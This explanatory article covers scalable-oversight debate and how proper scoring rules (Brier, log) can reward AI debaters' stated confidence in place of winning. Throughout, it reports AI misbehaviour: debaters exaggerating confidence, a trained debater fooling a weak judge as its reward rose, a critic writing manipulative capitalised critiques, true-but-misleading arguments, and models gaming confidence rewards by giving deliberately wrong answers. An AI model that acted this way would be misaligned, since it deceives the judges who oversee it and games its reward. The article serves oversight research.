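# Scoring AI debaters on their stated confidence instead of on winning

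## Debates, judges and scoring rules

In AI safety, debate is a training method in which two AI models, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge, a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer, which determines each debater's reward. The method belongs to scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Almost every experiment so far has rewarded the debaters for winning. A different approach asks each debater for the probability that its side is right and rewards it according to how accurate that probability turns out to be. The formulas for these rewards, called proper scoring rules, come from statistics, and forecasters have used them since the early 1950s.

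### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI debaters. Both see a question and state an answer, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, before a human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning. The debate is needed only in training, and afterwards the model can simply give its answer.

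Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement can change the judge's opinion, and the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change it. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a full list of considerations, and each debater has a reason to attack the other's weakest point, so a short debate might settle a question with an enormous number of relevant arguments. In an idealised version with perfect players and a judge limited to quick checks, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to include far harder problems than such a judge could settle alone. Irving and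 colleagues offer this as an analogy rather than a forecast about real models.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who lies gives its opponent a winning reply. Irving and colleagues then hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They rejected a design that would reward both debaters whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on lies that fit together. The zero-sum rule maintains adversarial pressure, meaning the reward a debater can gain by exposing its opponent's errors.

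The evidence on whether lies are harder to defend is mixed. The 2018 paper tested a toy version of debate in which the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, accuracy rose to 88.9%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates between people, many of them from a university debate team, about stories that the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who defended a wrong answer half the time.

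It is less clear that refutation makes judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a language model to debate the same kind of question, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. But the judge did just as well on one-turn debates, in which neither debater could respond to the other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) likewise found that rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. They also found that debate on code and logic problems helped only when the critic could tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge could alone.

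The most encouraging training result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). One debater, Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises her solution. When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, she learned to fool the weaker judge, and her reward climbed while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques, because in early runs without a limit he won almost every debate by writing at length. A debater's reward can therefore rise without the judge becoming more accurate, so it is important to distinguish the verdict, which is the answer the judge picks, from the true answer. The choice of judge also matters.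 *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps humans correct their judgments but does not do the same for weaker AI models, and it lists judge exploitation by trained debaters as an open problem.

### Three ways to pay a debater

The simplest reward scheme gives 1 to the debater the judge favours and 0 to the other. Irving and colleagues noted that this can encourage gambling. A Go player who is behind starts a risky fight because losing by more doesn't lower the score, and a debater who is behind has the same reason to gamble, possibly by misleading the judge. They suggested letting the judge give Alice any score a between −1 and 1, and Bob −a. Losing by more then lowers a debater's score, which discourages gambles that worsen the expected score.

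Most later experiments adopted a graded reward of this kind, based on the judge's credence, which is the probability the judge gives to each side. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a scheme in which a judge who is 75% confident in answer A earns debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Kenton and Janzer's team got a similar number by sampling their judge eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

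Arnesen and colleagues also used the judge's confidence as the debaters' reward, and tested its logarithm and log-odds as alternatives. Models trained on these alternatives won 41% and 42% of their debates, respectively, against a model trained on the plain probability, so the plain probability worked slightly better. The GPT-4 Turbo judge gave overconfident probabilities until the researchers fine-tuned it on human judgments.

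A binary win and a credence share are both win rewards. They depend on how far the judge favours a debater's side, and their formulas don't include the debater's own opinion of its case. The third reward, which a 2020 proposal brought into debate, is a score on a probability that the debater reports. This can be the probability that its side is right, which a trainer scores against the true answer, or the probability that the judge will rule for it, which a trainer scores against the verdict.

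Suppose debater A's answer is correct, A has stated a 60% probability that it is right, and the judge ends up 75% confident in it. Scoring by win or loss gives A 1, and scoring by the judge's confidence gives A 0.75. Scoring A's stated probability by its squared error against the true answer gives A a penalty of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which would be the same if the judge had ruled for B.

The credence share is easy to confuse with the score on a debater's own report, because both can use the same formula. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. This scores the judge's own report, so the judge does best by reporting honestly. They scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that *the judge* gave to the debater's answer. This does not elicit the debater's own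 confidence, and the debater does best by raising the judge's probability. The game is also no longer zero-sum, because the debaters' combined score is highest when the judge is undecided. With the judge at 50/50, each debater scores −1, for a total of −2. At 90/10, the scores are about −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of −3.47.

### Assigned and chosen sides

In the original design, the debaters choose what to defend, and both may choose the same answer. Irving and colleagues considered this a safety advantage because the training never deliberately rewards one player for deceiving the judge. Most experiments, however, have assigned the sides. The digit test had a designated liar, and Michael's and Arnesen's teams gave one debater the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Assigning sides guarantees that the debaters disagree, and it means the judge starts with even odds on the two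 answers. Bowman gave another reason when an audience member asked why debaters should argue for things they do not believe. He said nobody can assume that a model picks the side its evidence best supports, and he compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared "open debate" with a lone adviser that chose which answer to argue for. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly, and its opponent argues for the other answer. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at rejecting the model's wrong choices and a little worse at accepting its right ones.

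A debater who picks the likelier of two answers should report at least 50% confidence in it, but one with an assigned side may have to defend an answer it considers 20% likely. If it is scored on the accuracy of its stated confidence, it can argue for that answer and still report 20%. Irving and colleagues proposed something similar in 2018. For arguments built from many pieces of weak evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They added that such debates would need testing, because people often judge probabilistic arguments badly.

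### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents it as a game against Nature: the forecaster states a probability, Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster receives a penalty that depends on both. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes an event has, r the probability the forecaster reports, and x the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The rule is proper if no report has a better expected score, calculated using q, than r = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

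Many reasonable-looking payment rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster who reports probability r receives r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected payment is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r), which is linear in r with slope 2q − 1. A forecaster who believes the event is more likely than not therefore maximizes the expected payment by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the corresponding point about forecasts of continuous quantities, where the linear score is intuitively appealing but rewards exaggeration.

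The Brier score is the squared error (r − x)², a loss, so lower is better. With probability q the event happens and the loss is (1 − r)²; otherwise it is r². The expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it vanishes exactly when r = q. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every number and changes nothing else.)

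The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. The expected score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is

q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r) = (q − r) / (r(1 − r)),

which is positive while r is below q and negative once r is above it. The score therefore peaks at r = q and nowhere else.

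Take a debater who believes with probability 0.7 that its side is right, and who considers reporting 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0:

| Report | Brier loss if right | Brier loss if wrong | Expected Brier loss | Log score if right | Log score if wrong | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

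Exaggerating improves the debater's score in the 70% of cases where it is right, but the losses in the other 30% outweigh those gains. The two rules differ most when a debater is certain and wrong. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, while the log score has no lower limit, so anyone training a model on the log score would have to keep reports away from exactly 0 and 1. Small exaggerations have little effect under either rule. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 raises the expected Brier loss by 0.0025 and lowers the expected log score by about 0.006. A proper scoring rule makes the honest report the best one, but the incentive to correct a slightly exaggerated report can still be weak.

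### What a truthful report earns

Under the Brier score, a debater who truthfully reports its confidence q has an expected loss of q(1 − q). This loss is zero when the debater is certain and largest, at 0.25, when q is 50%. The corresponding reward, −q(1 − q), is a convex function of q, highest at both ends and lowest in the middle. The expected log score, q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), has a similar curve, with a minimum of −0.69 at 50%.

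Every proper rule has a convex curve of this kind. The expected payment for any fixed report is a weighted average of two fixed amounts, so it is a straight line in q. At each belief a truthful reporter gets the highest of these lines, so the curve is their upper edge, which can only bend upwards. The reverse also holds, by a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives a short proof. Any convex curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1 defines a proper rule. When someone reports r, the rule pays the height at 1 of the curve's tangent at r if the event happens, and the tangent's height at 0 if it does not. The tangent never rises above the curve, so a false report never has a higher expected payment than a truthful one, and if the curve is strictly convex it always has a lower one.

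The same curve shows how much a debater can expect to gain from new information. A debater at 50% expects a Brier loss of 0.25. Suppose that checking an argument would move its confidence to 90% or to 10%, with equal chances. Either way its expected loss would fall to 0.09, a gain of 0.16, ignoring the effort of checking. Wang and Yu describe this gain as the convexity of the curve at the starting belief, so a forecaster gains more from learning something when the curve bends more sharply there.

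### Why calibration is not enough

A debater is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that claims it gives 80% turn out right 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a debater can achieve it without knowing anything. If a coin flip decides who argues the correct side, a debater who always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives the judge no information. Its forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of forecasts near 0 and 1. They describe the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

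The Brier score measures both qualities. If a debater gives probability r to a group of claims and a fraction f of them are right, its average loss on those claims is (r − f)² + f(1 − f), by the same algebra as for a single belief. The first term is the calibration error, and the second is small only when the debater has separated its right claims from its wrong ones. A debater that always says 50%, and is right half the time, has an average loss of 0 + 0.25. A debater that says 90% or 10%, and is right at those rates, has an average loss of 0 + 0.09.

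A debater who says 90% or 10% when the true rates are 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. This debater knows something, but its overconfidence leaves it with the same loss as one who always says 50%. A trainer could reduce the loss to 0.21 by correcting its numbers to 70% and 30%.

### The condition behind the guarantee

Both derivations vary the report r while holding the belief q fixed. This is valid only if the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, as when a weather forecaster predicts rain. The true answer to a debated question meets this condition because it is settled before anyone speaks, but the judge's verdict does not, because the debaters' arguments are meant to influence it.

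## What a win reward gets wrong about honest uncertainty

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano brought proper scoring rules into debate in 2020. They had been testing debate with human debaters and saw that rewarding the winner encourages debaters to exaggerate their confidence.

### Debates between people

The tests began in 2019 at the AI company OpenAI. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how two people who understood a physics puzzle argued about it before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

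Free-text debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore made debaters break their arguments into short claims. Each debater could object to the opponent's claims, and the opponent had to concede or challenge each objection. The next round was about one challenged objection, and so on until the disagreement was narrow enough for the judge to settle. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

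These were exploratory trials. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for them. The case for scoring probabilities that came out of this work was an argument about incentives, and the team published no measurements of how debaters behaved under different scoring rules.

### The 98% example

A debate that depends on one narrow claim is hard to score when an honest expert is unsure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater reports 98% and the dishonest one reports 99.99%. A judge who picks the better answer will prefer the dishonest debater's figure 98% of the time, because it is closer whenever the claim is true.

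An honest debater cannot solve this by reporting slightly more confidence, because the opponent can report more still. When a claim is more likely true than not, the higher of the two reports wins whenever the claim is true, so each debater gains by going just above the other until both reach 100%. This happens even when the claim is only 51% likely, because a report of 52% beats an honest 51% in 51% of cases. The win reward therefore gives debaters a reason to reveal whether a claim is more likely true than false, but no reason to reveal how likely it is.

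Barnes and Christiano's solution is to score each probability with a proper scoring rule and train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. The change in training objective is essential. If a trainer calculated proper scores but then gave the win to whoever scored higher, the dishonest debater would still win 98% of the time, because it scores better whenever the claim is true. The honest debater benefits only if the reward reflects how badly its rival scores in the other 2% of cases.

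The table shows how far the honest debater is ahead in each case, assuming that the judge settles the claim correctly.

| | Claim true (98%) | Claim false (2%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, if the closer figure wins | Dishonest debater | Honest debater | Honest debater wins 2% of the time |
| Honest debater's lead, log score | −0.020 | +5.298 | +0.086 |
| Honest debater's lead, Brier score | −0.0004 | +0.0394 | +0.0004 |

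The log figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Under either rule, the honest debater scores slightly worse 49 times out of 50, but its advantage the other time more than makes up for this.

Barnes and Christiano name "KL distance" as their scoring rule, and describe it informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, and the distance measures how much worse one set of probabilities predicts events than the true set does. If the true probability is p and the rival reports r, it is

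p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

which gives 0.086 for p = 0.98 and r = 0.9999. The informal description fits the individual outcomes too. The honest debater gave the claim a 1 in 50 chance of being false, and the dishonest one gave it 1 in 10,000. If the claim is false, an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour the honest debater by 200 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 200 is 5.298. If it is true, the observer should favour the dishonest debater by only 1.02 to 1. This is a relative score, one debater's result minus the other's, and how much rivalry it preserves is a separate matter.

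### Why the log score punishes the exaggeration more

The honest debater's expected lead is 218 times larger under the log score than under the Brier score, but that ratio overstates the difference, because a trainer could multiply the Brier score by 218. A fairer comparison is how many true claims it takes to cancel the honest debater's gain from one false claim. It takes about 264 under the log score and about 99 under the Brier score, while one claim in 50 is false on average. To be reasonably sure that the honest debater was ahead (an average lead two standard errors above zero), an evaluator would need about 300 claims under the log score and about 800 under the Brier score, so the log score still does better, but by a factor of less than three.

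The remaining difference comes from how each rule measures an error. The expected Brier penalty for a false report is the squared distance between the report and the belief, here 0.0199², so reporting 51.99% for a 50% claim would incur the same penalty. The log score depends on ratios, and the dishonest debater has understated the chance of failure 200-fold. Exaggerating by 1.99 percentage points carries an expected log penalty of 0.0008 nats at 50% and 0.086 nats at 98%. Near certainty, the log score also penalizes overstatement more than understatement. A debater who reported 96.01% for the 98% claim would have an expected penalty of only 0.006 nats.

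Small differences near certainty matter a great deal in this kind of debate because the arguments are long. If an argument needs 30 independent claims and each is 98% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 55%. If each is 99.99% likely, the chance is 99.7%. One of Barnes and Christiano's argument trees had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded, and the debaters' widest disagreement over a final claim was roughly 100% against 96%. Barnes and Christiano noted that judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on such claims, which was probably asking too much of them. Most of these disagreements would barely change a Brier score.

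### What the log score costs

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained a single language model on the log score. To avoid infinite losses, they clipped its stated confidence, so that anything above 99.9% counted as 99.9%. In the 98% example, this would cut the honest debater's expected lead from 0.086 to 0.041 nats, because the dishonest debater's 99.99% would also count as 99.9%. That is a substantial loss, although the researchers considered the effect of clipping minor. Their model also reported its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. On that scale, an honest debater with a belief of 98% would do best to report 10, the same as the dishonest debater, so the lead would disappear. Anyone who chooses the log score for its behaviour near certainty therefore needs a fine scale and a clipping point very close to 100%.

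A very high clipping point makes the rewards more volatile. A debater who reports 99.99% loses 0.0001 when the claim is true and 9.2 when it is false, so rare failures supply most of the training signal. A batch of 64 claims like the one in the example has a 27% chance of containing no false claims, and in such a batch the exaggerator scores better on every claim. The exaggerator would also score better on such a batch under the Brier score, but the largest possible Brier loss is 1, so one unlucky claim cannot dominate the rest of the batch.

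Training can also go wrong when a model picks its own answer as well as its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tested rewards that combined a reward for correct answers with a score for the model's stated confidence in its answer. With the log score, the model soon learned to give an invalid answer and 0% confidence on nearly every question of a toy task, which made its calibration almost perfect but its accuracy zero. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier score being bounded.

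*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with a bounded confidence penalty, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than the model's best one. Suppose a model receives 1 for a correct answer, minus k times its Brier loss. If its best answer has a chance p of being right and it reports p truthfully, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1 this equals p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. The model then does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence, for a reward of exactly 0.

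Their training runs largely matched the algebra. They removed some of the sources from a reading test and looked at accuracy on its hard questions. A small model scored 21.0% when they rewarded only correctness, 20.3% with k = 1, and 9.6% with k = 2. Adding the log score at full weight cut accuracy to 2.0%, but at about a fifth of that weight accuracy was 20.9%. When they rewarded the model only for its confidence score, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset, whichever rule they used.

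These were single models with no opponent and no judge, but a debater who chooses its own answer would have the same incentive to pick one that is sure to be wrong. Assigning sides removes that incentive because the debater cannot switch answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues removed it by having the model answer first and then training only the confidence it reported. For chosen sides, the Brier score with k = 1 is the safer starting point. The log score makes more sense when the sides are fixed and the debaters disagree about claims that are nearly certain.

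### Claims that depend on each other

Separate probabilities for separate claims can hide what a debater knows. In another of Barnes and Christiano's examples, the dishonest debater argues that if claims A and B are both true, the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater has other good reasons for its answer, so it knows that A and B can't both be true, but it doesn't know which is false. If it gives each claim 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will calculate a 25% chance that both are true, instead of zero.

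Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, when one debater raises a series of questions, both debaters answer each question assuming that the earlier answers from the debater who raised them are correct. The honest debater can then report 50% for A, and 0% for B if A is true. Multiplying the two gives the correct probability that both are true, which is zero.

The rule also makes the scores fairer. Suppose exactly one of A and B is false, each is equally likely to be the false one, and the dishonest debater reports 90% for both. If the trainer scores the claims separately, the honest debater's log score is 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39 and the dishonest debater's is ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 = −2.41, so the honest debater leads by 1.02. If the answer on B is instead conditional on A, and the trainer scores it only when A is true, the honest debater scores −0.69 and the dishonest one averages −2.36. The lead grows to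 1.66 because separate scoring penalised the honest debater twice for the same uncertainty about which claim was false.

The same method works for longer arguments. If exactly one of four claims is false and nobody knows which, the honest probabilities for the four claims, each given that the earlier ones are true, are 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%. In a very long argument, though, the early figures are all close to 100%, so a judge who examines only a few steps learns little. This is one reason obfuscated arguments need a separate remedy.

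### Low confidence as a concession

Under the 2019 rules, a debater had to either concede an objection or challenge it. Barnes and colleagues realised that this choice didn't reliably show what a debater believed. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, even one it thinks is probably wrong. An honest debater should challenge the objection only if that gives it a better chance of winning than conceding would. The right inference from a concession therefore depends on the debaters' strategy, which depends on what the judge will infer. The team had not worked out how judges should handle this.

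A stated probability allows a partial concession. Take a debater who must defend an answer that it thinks has a 10% chance of being right, and whose report of that probability the trainer scores by the Brier rule:

| Stated confidence that its side is right | Loss if right (10%) | Loss if wrong (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (concedes everything) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
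| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% (concedes nothing) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The debater does best by reporting exactly what it believes. Conceding everything would raise its expected loss only slightly here, but under an unclipped log score it would risk an infinite loss. Being assigned the weaker side doesn't put the debater at a disadvantage, because an opponent with the same beliefs would report 90% for the other answer and have the same expected loss of 0.09. Under a win reward with an accurate judge, the debater on the weaker side would lose nine times out of ten and could improve its chances only by misleading the judge.

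Kenton and colleagues trained a critic, Bob, without such an option. One of the two prompts they tried told him to confirm correct solutions, but if he did and the judge agreed, every vote went to Alice and he earned nothing. In the training transcripts, Bob pointed out real mistakes, but he also wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Tan and colleagues found a milder version of this in single models, where those rewarded only for correct answers, whatever confidence they stated, were the most overconfident.

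A scored probability would let a critic like Bob earn a good reward on a correct solution by reporting that it is probably correct. Kenton and colleagues do not think that Bob has to be honest. They compare him to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt, and because they keep only Alice's first answer after training, they would accept a Bob who lies if that made Alice better. On that view, a scoring rule for Bob's confidence would solve a problem that doesn't matter. But they also call the content of his critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work, because much of it was a crude attempt to sway the judge. The word limit they imposed to control him may also have kept out useful criticism.

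### Dishonesty that the score does not reach

A proper scoring rule removes the reward for overstating a probability and for refusing to admit that a side is weak, but it does not discourage misleading arguments. The score depends only on the reported probability and the outcome. When the outcome is the true answer, two debaters who report the same probability get the same score, whatever they wrote.

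When an ice cube floating in a glass of water melts, the water level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. A debater assigned to argue that the level rises could report a 2% chance that its side is right, then tell the judge that melting ice turns into water and that adding water to a glass raises the level. Both statements are true, but they leave out displacement, which determines the answer. The debater's score would be the same if it had explained displacement in full.

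In their human debates, Barnes and colleagues often saw the dishonest debater break a problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. A scoring rule can't penalise this, because each claim deserves the high probability that the debater gives it. Barnes and Christiano dealt with it separately, by adding a question in every round about which answer is better, given everything that both sides have said. The honest debater can then dispute the otherwise unstated step from the claims to the conclusion.

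Ambiguous wording causes a similar problem. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus the air in another. A probability of 99% means little if the debater can decide later what the claim was. The team's solution was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that later became convenient. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team approximated this by going back to an earlier point in the debate or bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

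## Scoring the stated confidence against the true answer

The simplest way to score a debater's stated confidence is to compare it with the true answer on labelled questions, whose answers the trainer already knows. A mistaken judge can't distort the score, and a debater can't raise it by persuading anyone.

### How confident untrained debaters are

Without this kind of training, language models are overconfident when they debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each debate was on one of six policy motions and consisted of an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. These bets measure confidence about the verdict rather than about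 which side is right, because policy motions have no known correct answer to score against.

The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening to 83.3% after the final speech. Only one side can win, so calibrated debaters would average 50% across both sides, however unevenly matched they were. In 61.7% of debates, both sides ended at 75% or more. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong for any single debate. Each debater placed its last bet before reading its opponent's last speech, so both could have had good reasons for optimism, but such reasons could not justify an average of 83.3%.

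The researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself to rule out the possibility that models simply thought they were better than their opponents.

| Debate | Average bet after opening | Average bet after final speech | Both sides ended highly confident (about 75% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
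| Copies, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that can see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Telling the models the right number brought the average opening bet to 50%, but individual models varied from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini. Their confidence still rose during the debate. Another prompt, which asked debaters to think about why their opponent might win, cut the rise to about 3 percentage points but left the opening average at 67%.

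A scoring rule would penalize this overconfidence. If both debaters report an 83.3% chance of winning, their average Brier loss is 0.36 whoever wins, compared with 0.25 if both report 50%. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't tell which individual bets were wrong, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate, so their result is about average overconfidence. People have a similar bias. In an earlier study they cite, college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

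*CRAwDAD* (2025) looked at models' confidence in their answers instead. Two models debated questions about cause and effect and could change their answers. Neither model's confidence fell below 60%. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Models usually became more confident when they switched to their opponent's answer, and they did not become less confident when they kept their own.

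### What training does to single models

The best evidence that a scoring rule can correct this comes from models that answer questions without debating. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a reward for correctness minus the Brier loss, which is similar to letting a debater choose its side. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the log score with the answers held fixed, which is closer to assigning the side.

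Both teams measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points. The table compares the untrained model with one rewarded only for correct answers and one trained with a scoring rule.

| Training questions and rule | Test questions | Calibration error: untrained / correctness only / scoring rule | Accuracy: untrained / correctness only / scoring rule |
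|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reading, Brier | Same task | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 | 39.7% / 63.0% / 62.1% |
| Multi-step reading, Brier | Six other datasets | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 | 53.3% / 53.9% / 56.2% |
| Mathematics, Brier | Same subject | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 | 56.1% / 72.9% / 72.7% |
| Mathematics, Brier | Five other datasets | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 | 47.8% / 52.5% / 50.9% |
| Trivia, log | Same task | 0.35 / – / 0.02 | 63.1% / – / 63.1% |
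| Trivia, log | Medical exam questions | 0.45 / – / 0.11 | 50.7% / – / 51.6% |
| Trivia, log | Common-sense questions | 0.28 / – / 0.29 | 68.6% / – / 71.6% |

The model rewarded only for correctness had an accuracy of 63.0% on the reading task and a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier term to the reward reduced the error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. Changing the prompt helped much less. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error fell only to 0.34.

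Calibration alone can hide a lack of knowledge, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues also measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. Training raised the figure from 0.59 to 0.86 on trivia questions and from 0.54 to 0.64 on common-sense questions, where calibration did not improve.

The effect on accuracy is less settled. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the correctness-minus-Brier reward to a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the difference was only about one point (56.5% against 57.4%). When Tan and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was at most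 about 2 points lower than with a correctness reward alone.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals during training. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident answers are still more likely to be right. A training step that makes right answers more common then tends to raise its confidence, and a step that lowers its confidence tends to make right answers less common. This is consistent with the guarantee behind the Brier reward, which describes only what the best possible model would do. Training may still take a poor route towards that model.

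They fix this by training the two parts of the output separately. They reward the reasoning and answer for correctness, and give the confidence report its own reward. This brought accuracy on the AIME problems back to 41.6%, with a calibration error of 0.19 instead of 0.22. The confidence reward is the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. The target combines whether the answer was correct with the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. A debate trainer could use the same separation with a Brier score, so that the score on a debater's confidence would not directly change how it argues.

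More recent methods change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a reward based on the Brier score but also uses confidence that the model expresses while reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that stating confidence in words has drawbacks, and trains a numerical readout instead. In a debate, the opponent would find a readout harder to challenge because it has no written explanation.

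### When a debater picks its own answer

A debater that writes its own answer chooses both the answer and the confidence it reports. Let q be the probability that the answer is right and r the probability the debater reports. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss in either case, a truthful debater (r = q) has an expected reward of q². This increases with q, so the answer more likely to be right always has the higher expected reward.

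If the trainer uses the log score instead, a truthful debater expects

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with Brier loss | Expected reward with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

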